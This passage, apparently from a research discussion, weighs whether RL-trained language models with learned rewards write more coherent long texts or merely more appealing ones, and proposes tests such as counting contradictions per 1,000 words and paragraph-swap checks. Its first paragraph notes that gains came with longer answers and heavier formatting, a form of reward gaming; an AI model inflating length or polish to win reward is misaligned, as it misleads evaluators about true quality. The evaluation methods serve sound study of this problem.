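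The recent studies give stronger evidence that learned rewards can make long texts more appealing than that they make them more coherent. People strongly preferred the RL-trained stories, but they were judging overall quality. PrefBERT's smaller gain came with longer answers and far more formatting. The separate scores for coherence or connected events came from models, and the largest gains were on short stories, where the models being trained had made obvious mistakes beforehand. Better coherence could still plausibly explain part of the preference for the RL-trained stories, because the reward model took coherence into account and the weak-reward run rules out some other causes.

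A team can measure coherence directly by removing the formatting, giving both models the same target length and asking raters to mark contradictions, repeated points and events without a cause. A pleasant style has less influence on the number of these faults marked per 1,000 words than on an overall score.

The shuffling method from 2018 also works as a test for readers. The team makes a second copy of each text with two paragraphs swapped and asks readers which copy is the original. The swap is easy to spot when each paragraph builds on the last, but hard to spot in a list of loosely related points, even if every sentence reads well. If readers find the original more often for the trained policy than for the base model, the policy's texts depend more on their order. This is a sign of better organisation, since greater length or polish can't easily produce the same result.
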